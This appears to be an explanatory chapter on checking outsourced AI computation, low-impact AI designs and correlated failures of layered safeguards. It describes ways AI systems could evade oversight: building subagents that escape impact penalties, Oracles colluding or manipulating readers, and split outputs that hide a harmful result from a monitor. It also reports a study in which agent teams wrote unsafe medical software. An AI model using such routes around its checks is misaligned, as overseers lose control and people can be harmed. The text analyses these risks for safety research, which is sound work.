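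These proofs used to require far too much computation to be practical for AI. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) wrote that a proof typically took between a thousand and a billion times as much computation as the job itself. In 2025, Arun and colleagues still put the figure at 10,000 times or more.

The cost has since fallen sharply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves what a model with 32 billion parameters computed on 4,096 tokens. Generating the proof takes one graphics card 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

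The proof covers only a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem. On one test, this version's most likely next word fragment matched the original model's only 86% of the time. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Sable also gradually reveals the model's parameters, so it suits models that are already public.

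Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a provable inference prototype that keeps the model's parameters secret. FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). It handles a model with 400 billion parameters that uses only about 16 billion of them per token. Solberg notes that by default each proof checks just one token of the reply.

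Some systems save work by proving only part of a computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the worker commits to a whole run of a model and then proves only a sample of its layers, which makes proofs practical for models with 70 billion parameters. If a worker tampered with one layer out of 80 and the requester sampled ten at random, the requester would catch the tampering one time in eight.

Training remains much harder to prove. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a single step of fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For now, proofs are practical for valuable answers from a model, and refereed delegation is the more realistic way to check training.

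### When honesty pays

A requester doesn't have to check every job if workers caught cheating lose enough money. Suppose a worker puts down a deposit d and earns r for a job that costs c to do. The requester audits the job with probability p, and an audit always reveals cheating. A worker caught cheating loses both the pay and the deposit.

An honest worker earns r − c. A worker who does nothing has no costs, keeps the pay with probability 1 − p, and loses the deposit with probability p, so expects (1 − p)r − pd. Honesty pays at least as well if

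r − c ≥ (1 − p)r − pd

which simplifies to

p(r + d) ≥ c

If the pay is 1.2, the work costs 1 and the deposit is 9, p × 10.2 must be at least 1, so auditing 9.8% of jobs is enough. With no deposit, the requester would have to audit 83% of jobs, and with a deposit of 99, only 1%.

Planted keys make deposits unnecessary. Because every task then contains its own audit, a worker who does nothing will almost certainly lose the pay of 1.2, which is more than doing the work would have cost.

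When workers are paid also matters. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) considers AI services that pay workers as soon as they answer, because waiting for a possible audit would delay every reply. A worker caught cheating then keeps the pay and loses only the deposit, so the condition becomes pd ≥ c. In the example, the requester would have to audit 11.1% of jobs instead of 9.8%. If the penalty were only half the deposit, the share would double to about 22%.

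A very large deposit with very few audits can satisfy the inequality, but it is hard on honest workers if audits are sometimes wrong. An honest worker in the example earns a profit of 0.2 per job, and one wrong verdict costs 10.2, the profit from 51 jobs. With a deposit of 99, it would cost the profit from 501 jobs. Small workers couldn't afford that risk, so exact arithmetic and well-chosen tolerances matter as much as the size of the deposit.

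Auditors also need a reason to do their work. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which anyone can challenge a result. A committee then reruns the job, and if at least two thirds of its members find against the worker, the challenger and the committee share the worker's forfeited deposit. This rewards people for catching cheats, but it also gives the committee a financial interest in guilty verdicts. If nobody cheats, challengers earn nothing for checking. In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) argue that in TrueBit, an earlier system of this kind, workers would end up cheating a small part of the time. Planted errors could help by giving auditors something to find.

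### Workers who agree to cheat together

A requester who gives each job to two workers can compare their answers and audit only when they differ. But the workers could agree on a false answer and both get paid without doing the work. Dong and colleagues designed contracts that make such agreements unprofitable. The contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold deposits and pay them out automatically.

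Under the prisoner's contract, each worker puts down a deposit. If their answers match, both get paid. If not, a trusted third party repeats the job for a fee. A worker who lied loses their deposit, and an honest worker receives what is left of that deposit after the fee. The table shows what a worker gains or loses after costs, using the same numbers as before and a fee of 3.

| | The other worker is honest | The other worker gives the agreed false answer |
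|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Agreed false answer | −9 | 1.2 |

Each worker earns more by being honest, whatever the other does. Two workers who colluded would each earn 1.2, but either could earn 6.2 by betraying the other. Dong and colleagues prove that honesty is the only stable outcome if the deposit is larger than the cost of the work plus the fee, here 4.

This works only if the workers can't bind each other to the plan, but they can write contracts too. In the colluder's contract, one worker offers the other a bribe, and each puts down a second deposit, which they lose if they tell the truth. With a bribe of 0.5 and a second deposit of 15, the briber earns 0.7 from the false answer and the other worker earns 1.7. Each would earn only 0.2 for honest work, and a traitor would now lose money.

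The requester could offer a bigger reward for honesty, but the colluders could then raise their own deposit, and so on without end. The traitor's contract avoids this race by rewarding a worker for reporting the plan while appearing to go along with it:

1. The worker waits until the other has signed the colluder's contract, reports this to the requester, and only then signs too.
2. It gives the agreed false answer in public, so that it keeps the bribe and its second deposit.
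3. It gives the requester the correct answer under the traitor's contract.
4. The third party repeats the job and finds that both public answers were false, so both workers lose their first deposits.
5. The requester makes up the traitor's loss and adds a reward.

The traitor ends up with 6.7, and the worker who offered the bribe loses 9.5. Anyone thinking of offering a bribe can work this out beforehand, so nobody should offer one. If someone does, the requester still gets the correct answer for 1.2, half the normal price for two workers, after collecting the two deposits and paying the fee and the reward. A worker who falsely reports a plot loses a smaller deposit of 3.

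Dong and colleagues' method needs a third party that can repeat the whole job. Kong and colleagues' minimal refereed mechanism doesn't, and it doesn't require anyone to put down a deposit. Each worker submits an answer, its running time and the fingerprint of its record. If the submissions match, both workers receive slightly more than their costs. If they don't, a referee finds the first point of disagreement, as in refereed delegation, and pays the winner about twice as much and the loser nothing.

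Suppose two workers do the same job, which costs each of them 1. Each is paid 1.2 if their submissions match, and if they don't, the winner of the dispute is paid 2.4. Two workers who colluded to submit the same answer without doing the work would earn 1.2 each, but one who did the work and told the truth would earn 1.4 after costs. Kong and colleagues prove that with suitable payments, honest computation is the only equilibrium, meaning the only state in which neither worker can gain by changing plans alone. The referee's work grows only with the logarithm of the size of the job, and if both workers are honest, it only has to compare two submissions.

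Betrayal gains a worker only 0.2 extra in this example, so a small side payment could outweigh it. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only if the workers can't make binding promises to each other, and the colluder's contract is such a promise. A requester therefore has to trust either a third party with a lot of computing power or that the workers have no secret contract.

### What these schemes assume about people

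Both payment schemes assume that workers care only about money and that the money comes only from the contracts. Dong and colleagues exclude bribes from outsiders, such as a competitor of the requester. If a competitor offered each worker 20 for a false answer, a deposit of 9 would not deter them. Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposit above whatever an outsider might offer, but the requester may not know how much that is. No payment or deposit can deter a worker who is willing to lose any amount of money to ruin the job. Refereed delegation can still expose such a worker if another worker is honest, and a cryptographic proof doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

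The threat of betrayal can keep two workers honest only if they are really separate. A single company posing as both would earn 2.4 by submitting the same false answer twice, but only 1.4 by doing the job once and submitting the result twice. It would lose 2.8 if it reported itself under the traitor's contract, so the contracts give it no reason to be honest.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. John Douceur, who described the problem in 2002, showed that it is almost always possible unless a central authority vouches for each participant's identity. Choosing workers at random helps only while the attacker has a small share of the identities. An attacker with 10% of them would receive both copies of a task about 1% of the time, but that rises to 81% for an attacker with 90%.

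The referee also has to be honest. A worker about to lose a deposit of 9 would gain by paying the referee 5 for a favorable verdict, and larger deposits make larger bribes worthwhile. Refereed delegation offers some protection because the disputed step is so small that bystanders can repeat it and expose a false verdict. Checking the verdict is much harder if the referee has to repeat the whole job. EigenAI relies on a committee instead, with votes in proportion to deposits, so anyone who supplied more than a third of the deposits could block a verdict.

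### Correct work can still do harm

All these methods establish that a worker did the assigned job, but none shows that the job was harmless. Woodcock and colleagues similarly explain that verified computation checks whether a worker ran the given program, not whether the program is a good one.

In the key search, finding the correct key earns 1.2 whether it opens the family archive or a stranger's account. Good checks may help the thief more than the owner, because the owner could ask friends for help, while the thief probably has to hire strangers. With automatic contracts, the thief and the strangers would not need to trust each other.

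A worker can even lose a deposit for trying to prevent harm. Suppose a worker under the prisoner's contract finds the key, realises that it belongs to a stranger, and reports "nothing found". The other worker reports the key, the third party confirms it, and the first worker loses the deposit of 9, just as a lazy worker would. An overseer who wants workers to refuse harmful jobs would need to let them withdraw without losing their deposits, but lazy workers would use that exception too.

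Researchers have started to extend these methods from checking calculations to judging quality. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) considers someone who has to choose the more accurate of two AI models, such as ones that predict how proteins interact. Testing even one prediction could take an expensive experiment. Two competing parties report how the models perform on many examples, and the person choosing can settle their disagreements with a single experiment, as long as one of the parties is honest.

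A similar contest might one day help people compare how dangerous two programs are, although there is often no test of harm comparable to the experiment that can settle whether two proteins interact. The two parties may also need an enormous amount of computation when the models differ very little.

Proofs can support a safety rule once someone has written the rule as a program. For example, a provider could prove that it ran an approved filter on a prompt before it released the answer. This would stop the provider from quietly skipping the filter, but it wouldn't catch prompts that the filter misses. Anthropic suggests that proofs could also help verify compliance with rules that limit the pace of AI development.

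### Making misuse expensive

The logic behind deposits can be turned against misuse if the requester, and not only the worker, has something to lose. Suppose that misuse would bring the requester a gain g, that an overseer manages to prove it and trace it with probability q, and that the penalty is L. Misuse doesn't pay if

qL ≥ g

Penalties are much less effective at deterring misuse than at deterring lazy workers. An audit that repeats the job reveals cheating almost every time, but to catch misuse the overseer has to discover the harm, connect it to a particular computation and find out who ordered it. If a thief expects to gain $100,000 and the overseer succeeds in one case out of 20, the penalty has to be $2 million to deter the theft.

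Taking a deposit from the requester before the job starts, and keeping it if someone proves harm, is one way to ensure that the money is there. This requires a definition of harm that a court or arbitrator can apply and evidence that links the harm to the job. The requester would also wait a long time to get the money back, because stolen data may not be used for years. Someone recovering a family archive could hardly put down $2 million, nor could researchers, students and small charities unless an insurer covered it for them. A wealthy criminal group might treat the deposit as a cost of doing business, and a government might not care about it at all.

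Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens, doesn't tie up anyone's money in advance. But it works only if victims can identify the defendant, bring them to court and collect the money. Someone with $50,000 can't pay $2 million in damages, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring insurance, as many countries do for nuclear power stations. Insurers would then have a reason to check what their customers compute, though they would struggle to price coverage for disasters that have never happened.

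Who is liable for misuse also matters. Workers who handle one encrypted fragment can't know what it is for, so making them liable would mostly drive away volunteers, and projects such as Folding@home would lose many of their computers. A company that rents out machines can more easily ask customers what their jobs are for. But if it is liable for everything its customers do, it will probably turn away those it doesn't know, and smaller competitors may be unable to afford the lawyers and insurance.

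Rewards for reporting make harm more likely to come to light, which raises q. They work like the traitor's contract, except that the reporter reveals the purpose of the job instead of a false answer. The reporter has to know that purpose, so rewards are most useful against groups that need many insiders. They do little against a requester who keeps the plan secret and either divides the work, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, or encrypts it.

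A reward can also tempt people to invent a case, or to order a harmful job under one name and report it under another. The overseer can make the second trick unprofitable by keeping the reward smaller than the deposit the requester forfeits. Charging reporters a fee they lose if they are wrong would discourage false reports, but would also silence badly paid workers who have real suspicions. People who fear their employer or government need to be able to report anonymously, which makes them harder to pay.

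Every penalty is weaker if the offender can return under a new name, so an overseer may want to make new identities expensive. With the limit of 1% of the keys per account, a thief trying to steal $500 needs 100 accounts to be sure of success, so a charge of more than $5 per account would make the theft unprofitable. The archive's owner could have the limit lifted and would therefore pay for only one account.

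A charge is less likely to deter people who have more to gain. At $5 each, the 3,500 or so accounts in the campaign to copy Claude's abilities would have cost about $17,500, which is very little compared with the value of a leading AI model. A charge high enough to deter a large company would keep out most individuals, especially in poorer countries.

The overseer could require each new account to solve a computational puzzle instead of paying a fee. This doesn't require a bank account or a name, but someone with thousands of hijacked servers can solve the puzzles at other people's expense, while an honest person with an old phone may have to wait for hours.

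Verified identity documents are the strongest barrier, because most people have only one set. They make bans effective and help stateful monitoring link requests to the right person. Checking them requires a reliable issuing authority and a provider that keeps the documents safe. Criminals can buy stolen documents or pay other people to register. Requiring documents would also shut out people who have none, and dissidents and journalists for whom a record of their requests could be dangerous. An overseer could limit this harm by letting anyone run small jobs anonymously and asking for documents only above a certain size, though a patient requester could still split a large job into small anonymous ones.

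## Dividing a high-impact result between low-impact systems

Deposits and penalties work on people because people have something to lose. If the danger comes from an AI system's own goal, its designers can try to make changing the world as little as possible part of that goal. A low-impact AI told to make paperclips would make a few and leave everything else alone. But an important result is a large change, so such a system seems unable to produce one.

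Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a way around this. Two systems each produce part of the result, and neither part has much effect without the other. The proposal relies on the fact that harmless parts can make a harmful whole, which earlier sections treated as a danger.

### What counts as low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the system the goal of maximising

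U = u − μR

where u is its score for the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. They put a ceiling on u, so that success at the task can never outweigh an enormous impact.

A system's impact is measured against a world in which nobody succeeded in turning it on. To keep that world possible, the "on" signal might pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Later research on side effects often uses a similar do-nothing baseline, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

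The comparison is between probabilities, not actual outcomes. Suppose an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this tips a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein would not count this as high impact, because many other small things could have tipped the result.

One of their measures uses millions or billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. An AI that took over the world would find it very hard to leave them all undisturbed. If v is one complete set of values for these facts, the penalty is

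R = the largest value of |P(v | on) − P(v | off)| for any v

This formula can miss a huge change that is spread across many possible futures. Suppose there are a million equally likely futures without the AI, and the AI replaces them all with a million different ones, also equally likely. No single future's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is tiny. Adding up the differences would reveal the change. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as one option. Another is to ask how much evidence someone would need, perhaps 50 years later, to tell whether the AI had ever run.

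With a good measure and a large μ, the system does nothing. Its designers could lower μ until the system acts, but there may be no setting that is both safe and useful. The system might stay idle through a million small reductions and then become dangerous at the next one. The designers could also exempt the system's message from the penalty, but then nothing would make the message safe.

### Two coordinates for one laser

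In *High impact from low impact* (2015), Armstrong imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could destroy it. Aiming the laser requires an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. A single low-impact system would not supply both, because saving the planet is a very large impact.

Armstrong therefore uses two systems. System X gives the x-coordinate on the assumption that system Y's signal will be scrambled. On that assumption, the laser will miss whatever X does, so giving the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact and earns X its task score. System Y gives the correct y-coordinate because it makes the same assumption about X's signal. Neither signal is actually scrambled, so the laser hits the asteroid.

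The impact of one coordinate is small but not zero. If the laser has 1,000 settings in each direction and only one pair is right, a correct x-coordinate with a random y-coordinate hits one time in 1,000, compared with one in a million for two random numbers. A very strict penalty might stop X from giving even one coordinate. One reader pointed out that X should account for people getting the y-coordinate some other way, so the assumption has to rule out every source of it, not just system Y.

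### From coordinates to yes-or-no questions

Dividing a single "yes" or "no" between systems isn't as easy as dividing a pair of coordinates, but another reader found a way. Let Q be the answer that people want, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let H be the answer to an unrelated question that AI systems can solve and people can't. As far as people know, H is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The question might be whether the solution to some very long time-lock puzzle is an odd number.

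System X outputs Q XOR H, which is 1 only if the two differ. System Y outputs H. Taking the XOR of the two outputs recovers Q in all four cases:

| Q | H | X outputs Q XOR H | Y outputs H | XOR of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

People who don't know H can't learn anything about Q from X's output alone, because X is equally likely to output 0 or 1 whether Q is 0 or 1. Y's output is H, which is independent of Q.

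Each system assumes that the other will output a coin flip. The XOR of any bit and a coin flip is another coin flip, so on that assumption neither system's output can affect the answer people get.

This is the earlier coin-toss example of secret sharing, with H in place of the coin. Both systems can work out H separately, so nobody has to send them the same coin toss. But H is a fixed fact, so anyone who solves the puzzle can read Q from X's output alone. H must be equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it were 1 nine times out of ten and Q started at 50%, a 1 from X would make "no" 90% likely. Each question also needs a new H, or people could compare two of X's outputs and learn whether the answers were the same.

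### What the safety argument assumes

The argument that these arrangements are safe has three premises:

1. The penalty R measures impact correctly.
2. Each system acts on the false assumption it is given.
3. No system builds something that behaves differently once the assumption fails.

Even a good measure of impact can fail when the system applies it to an imaginary future. If X assumes that the asteroid will strike, it has little reason to avoid harm after the strike. One reader imagined an AI that pays for more hardware with a Ponzi scheme, and recruits only people who won't want their money back before the asteroid hits.

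In a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy added that a "correct" coordinate could still be dangerous if it had unintended effects on the world. If people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, she would rather use a system that only solves mathematical problems. That seems right for this example, though it doesn't cover questions for which nobody has such a model.

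### Acting on a false assumption

Lying to X about Y would be fragile, because a capable system might see through the lie. Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* changes the system's goal instead of its beliefs. X gets a fixed score C whenever Y's signal comes through intact, whatever X has done. Its expected score for an action a is then

P(scrambled) × U(a) + P(intact) × C

where U(a) is its score for that action if Y's signal is scrambled. The second term is the same for every action, so only the first can affect X's choice. This holds even if X knows that the chance of scrambling is one in a million.

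The method requires that X can't influence Y's signal. If C were higher than anything X could otherwise earn, X would gain by protecting the signal. A commenter objected that the method produces the same behaviour as a false belief, so it can't be safer. Armstrong didn't give a case where the two differed, but thought changing a goal consistently was easier than changing one belief and adjusting all the related ones.

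*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a design in which a similar assumption is occasionally true. An Oracle is an AI that only answers questions. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads its answer, and an automatic system later scores the answer against events. The Oracle gets no score when people do read its answer, so it has no reason to manipulate them.

They trained a small network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for published ones, because publication changed the profits. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6.

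Many answers, unlike an asteroid's position, depend on who reads them. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that once someone reads an answer, the assumption that nobody will is plainly false, and the answer may describe a world different from the real one. Heitzig would have the Oracle take its influence into account and report a set of probabilities fixed by a rule, so it has no choice about what to report. The XOR method has the same limitation, since it works only for yes-or-no questions whose answer stays the same whether or not anyone learns it.

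*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a predictor has to ignore the effects its answer could have through other AIs, as well as the answer's direct effects. It proposes having the model predict a world with no powerful AIs.

### When a system builds another system

Armstrong himself raised the main objection to the third premise. Suppose X builds a robot to deliver the x-coordinate. The robot might behave perfectly if Y's signal is scrambled and do something terrible if it isn't. X's goal doesn't penalize harm in the second case, even though that is the case that actually happens. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a plan that does nothing if the other system is off and starts a nuclear war if it is on. X could choose such a plan without aiming to start a war.

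In reply, Armstrong proposed an extra condition. A superintelligence that watches everything X sends out, and knows that X is making some assumption but not what it is about, should be unable to work out that the assumption concerns Y. A robot with special instructions for the arrival of Y's signal would reveal that it does. Armstrong argued that if the robot's program doesn't refer to Y even indirectly, the robot is probably safe in both cases, because X can't foresee every situation and so has to make the robot harmless in general.

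The condition comes from Armstrong's *Restrictions that are hard to hack*, which compares an AI to a child told to play quietly. A child who is quiet all evening doesn't reveal when the parent checks, as one who goes silent only around midnight would. Armstrong later added a note that the method "doesn't seem to work, as stated". For example, a system that had to put gold in every paperclip could hide the rule by aiming for a certain price, or by leaving the iron impure enough to contain a few gold atoms. These are very different behaviors, but both would satisfy the condition. His reply therefore describes what a safe robot would be like but doesn't give a reliable way to get one.

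Armstrong tried again in *Presidents asteroids natural categories and reduced impact*. There, the robot's goal may refer only to events whose probability changes by less than a factor of 100 depending on whether the other system is on. The probability of meeting the other system's robot would change by far more than that, so such a meeting couldn't change the robot's goal. But the limit could still allow a 0.1% chance of nuclear war to rise to 10%. In the comments, he suggested lowering the limit to 2 and making an exception for the asteroid's deflection. He wrote that he was not sure the idea was sound.

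Forbidding such creations would require defining them. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong asks whether the definition should cover a company, a person the AI has won over, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. He also notes that a system with a limit on its computing could build one without it.

The problem also affects newer impact measures such as attainable utility preservation, which penalises a system for changing how well it could pursue various other goals. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how a robot in a simple grid world can evade one version of this measure. The robot builds a second one that does nothing for two turns and then acts without restriction. Because of the delay, the second robot doesn't affect what the first could achieve on its own, so building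 it incurs no penalty. The first robot then stands still for ever, and that version counts this as no impact, whatever the second robot does.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines low impact with four other goals and ranks it fourth, below deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance of failure, including for agents that create other agents, provided the system has learned the goals accurately enough. But Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent that an attacker has modified, whether it will ever break the rules.

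Armstrong's construction is most convincing when each system can output only a coordinate or a single bit and has no other way to act. A single bit cannot encode the design of a robot. Systems that move around are much harder to trust. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that two robots, each built to act as if the other were off, would see each other working, and their behavior would then be unpredictable.

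### Power moves to whoever combines the outputs

Even if all three premises hold, the construction restrains only the AI systems. The requester still receives both outputs and decides how to use them.

Dividing the result may even help a requester who wants to do harm. A thief could get a 40-bit key by asking 40 yes-or-no questions, one for each bit, with a new H each time. X would have to find the key and might understand what it was for. A single low-impact system would have a reason to refuse if its penalty covered break-ins, but X would not, because it assumes the thief receives 40 random bits. A monitor that saw only one system's outputs would also see only random bits.

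Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same kind of combination as a danger. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, and they ask two Oracles for one each. Each Oracle can choose among 32 safe messages, but there are 1,024 possible pairs, and some may be dangerous. The Oracles might collude unless people can score the first and shut it down before starting the second.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making low-impact systems indifferent to one another, so that their separate decisions don't add up to a large impact. Indifference removes a system's reason to plan a joint effect, but a person can still cause one. The asteroid example works because X and Y are indifferent to each other.

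An overseer could withhold Y's output until it approved the question, so that H would work like a key. This would be easy for an asteroid, but for most questions the overseer would again have to judge what the requester intends. A requester with access to another capable AI could also ask it for H and bypass the overseer.

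## When the chance of a catastrophe can be made small

No safeguard described so far works every time, so an overseer will usually combine several and hope that they rarely all fail at once.

Suppose a harmful job has to get past an identity check, a filter and a human reviewer, each of which misses one harmful job in ten. If their failures are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the others, all three miss the job with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

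Risks add up instead when any one of many workers could cause the harm, for example by leaking a dangerous result. If each of n workers does so independently with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1,000 workers and a risk of one in 10,000 each, this comes to about 9.5%.

Distributed systems often combine both arrangements. A requester might be able to try 50 providers, each with the three safeguards above. Each provider lets the job through with probability 0.001, so the chance that at least one does is about 5%. Adding a fourth, equally effective independent safeguard at every provider would cut this to 0.5%, but a single provider with no safeguards would raise it to 100%.

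### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several safeguards fail together. For instance, a thief with an administrator's password might be able to switch off the identity check, the filter and the review queue at once.

Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from such a shared cause. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.01, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons with a probability of about 0.09. The chance that all three fail is roughly

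0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.011

This is eleven times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding more safeguards would barely help, since even ten would fail together 1% of the time. With 50 such providers, the chance that at least one lets the job through rises from 5% to about 42%, if the providers fail independently.

If the 1,000 workers all run the same software and can only fail together, the chance of any leak falls from 9.5% to 0.01%, but any leak then involves every worker. This is a good trade if one leak does as much damage as a thousand, but not if the damage grows with the number of leaks.

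### Whether separately written programs fail separately

Engineers have tried to get independence through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and each output is chosen by vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this method with 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote for a simple missile-defence problem. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

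The programs were very reliable. In a million further tests, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of them too.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They had used one small problem, and concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of the method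 criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language produced 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points where the problem required the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

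Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. But independent programs would have done far better. With 115 expected coincidences spread over 1,128 possible pairs, each pair would have coincided about 0.1 times. A group of three contains three pairs, so it would have failed about 0.3 times in a million tests.

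The vote mainly removed the effect of a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed only 419 times. But when two members of a group make the same mistake, they outvote the one that is right.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 programming-contest problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When one model had written all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

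### Models that make the same mistakes

An overseer who uses one AI model to check another also relies on the two making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time.

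A third is a rather low baseline, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. More worryingly, the errors of accurate models were more alike than those of weak models, even when the models came from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. A second model from another company may therefore catch far fewer errors than its own accuracy suggests.

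Choosing models for their differences may not help much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 groups of models that were most diverse on one measure with other groups of similar ability. Models in the diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

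*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that getting models from different vendors is only weak evidence that they will fail independently. AI companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. The paper recommends measuring how often models fail together, and again after every update. It also points out that a group of models can't correct an error in the specification they all follow. Similarly, if a list of dangerous DNA sequences leaves one out, every company that screens orders against that list will miss it.

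### Safeguards that rely on one another

Adding people or AI agents to a task can also make each of them less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

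With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 1 to 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An overseer therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from tests of the model on its own, or even from tests of a team on another task.

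Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and fix the problem if they noticed it. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4.

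This is good evidence for the explanation, though it doesn't prove it. Another AI model judged the behaviours from transcripts, and something else might have caused both the behaviours and the unsafe programs. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The study covered only Claude models, so other companies' models might behave differently.

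Diffusion of responsibility can undo the benefit of extra safeguards. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of harmful jobs when working alone, but 50% when two others are also checking. Three such reviewers would all miss the same harmful job 12.5% of the time, even if their misses were otherwise independent, which is worse than one reviewer alone. Putting one person or agent in charge avoids this problem, but makes the result depend heavily on them.

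### Small risks repeated many times

A very small risk becomes a large one if people take it often enough. If a job has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and people run it a million times, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A million runs cause one catastrophe on average, but some sets of a million runs would cause several and others none, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is less than 100%.

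To keep the total risk of a catastrophe below 1% over a million runs, the risk per run would have to be no more than about one in 100 million. At that risk per conversation, a provider that handles a million conversations a day would reach a total risk of about 1% in one day. To stay below 1% for ten years, it would need a risk of no more than about one in 360 billion per conversation.

Testing can't establish rates this low. A system with failure rate p passes all of n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, an overseer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. For a thousand tests, that bound is 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in 100 million with the same confidence would take 300 million tests without a failure.

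Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure in systems such as aircraft controls. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be about 114 years.

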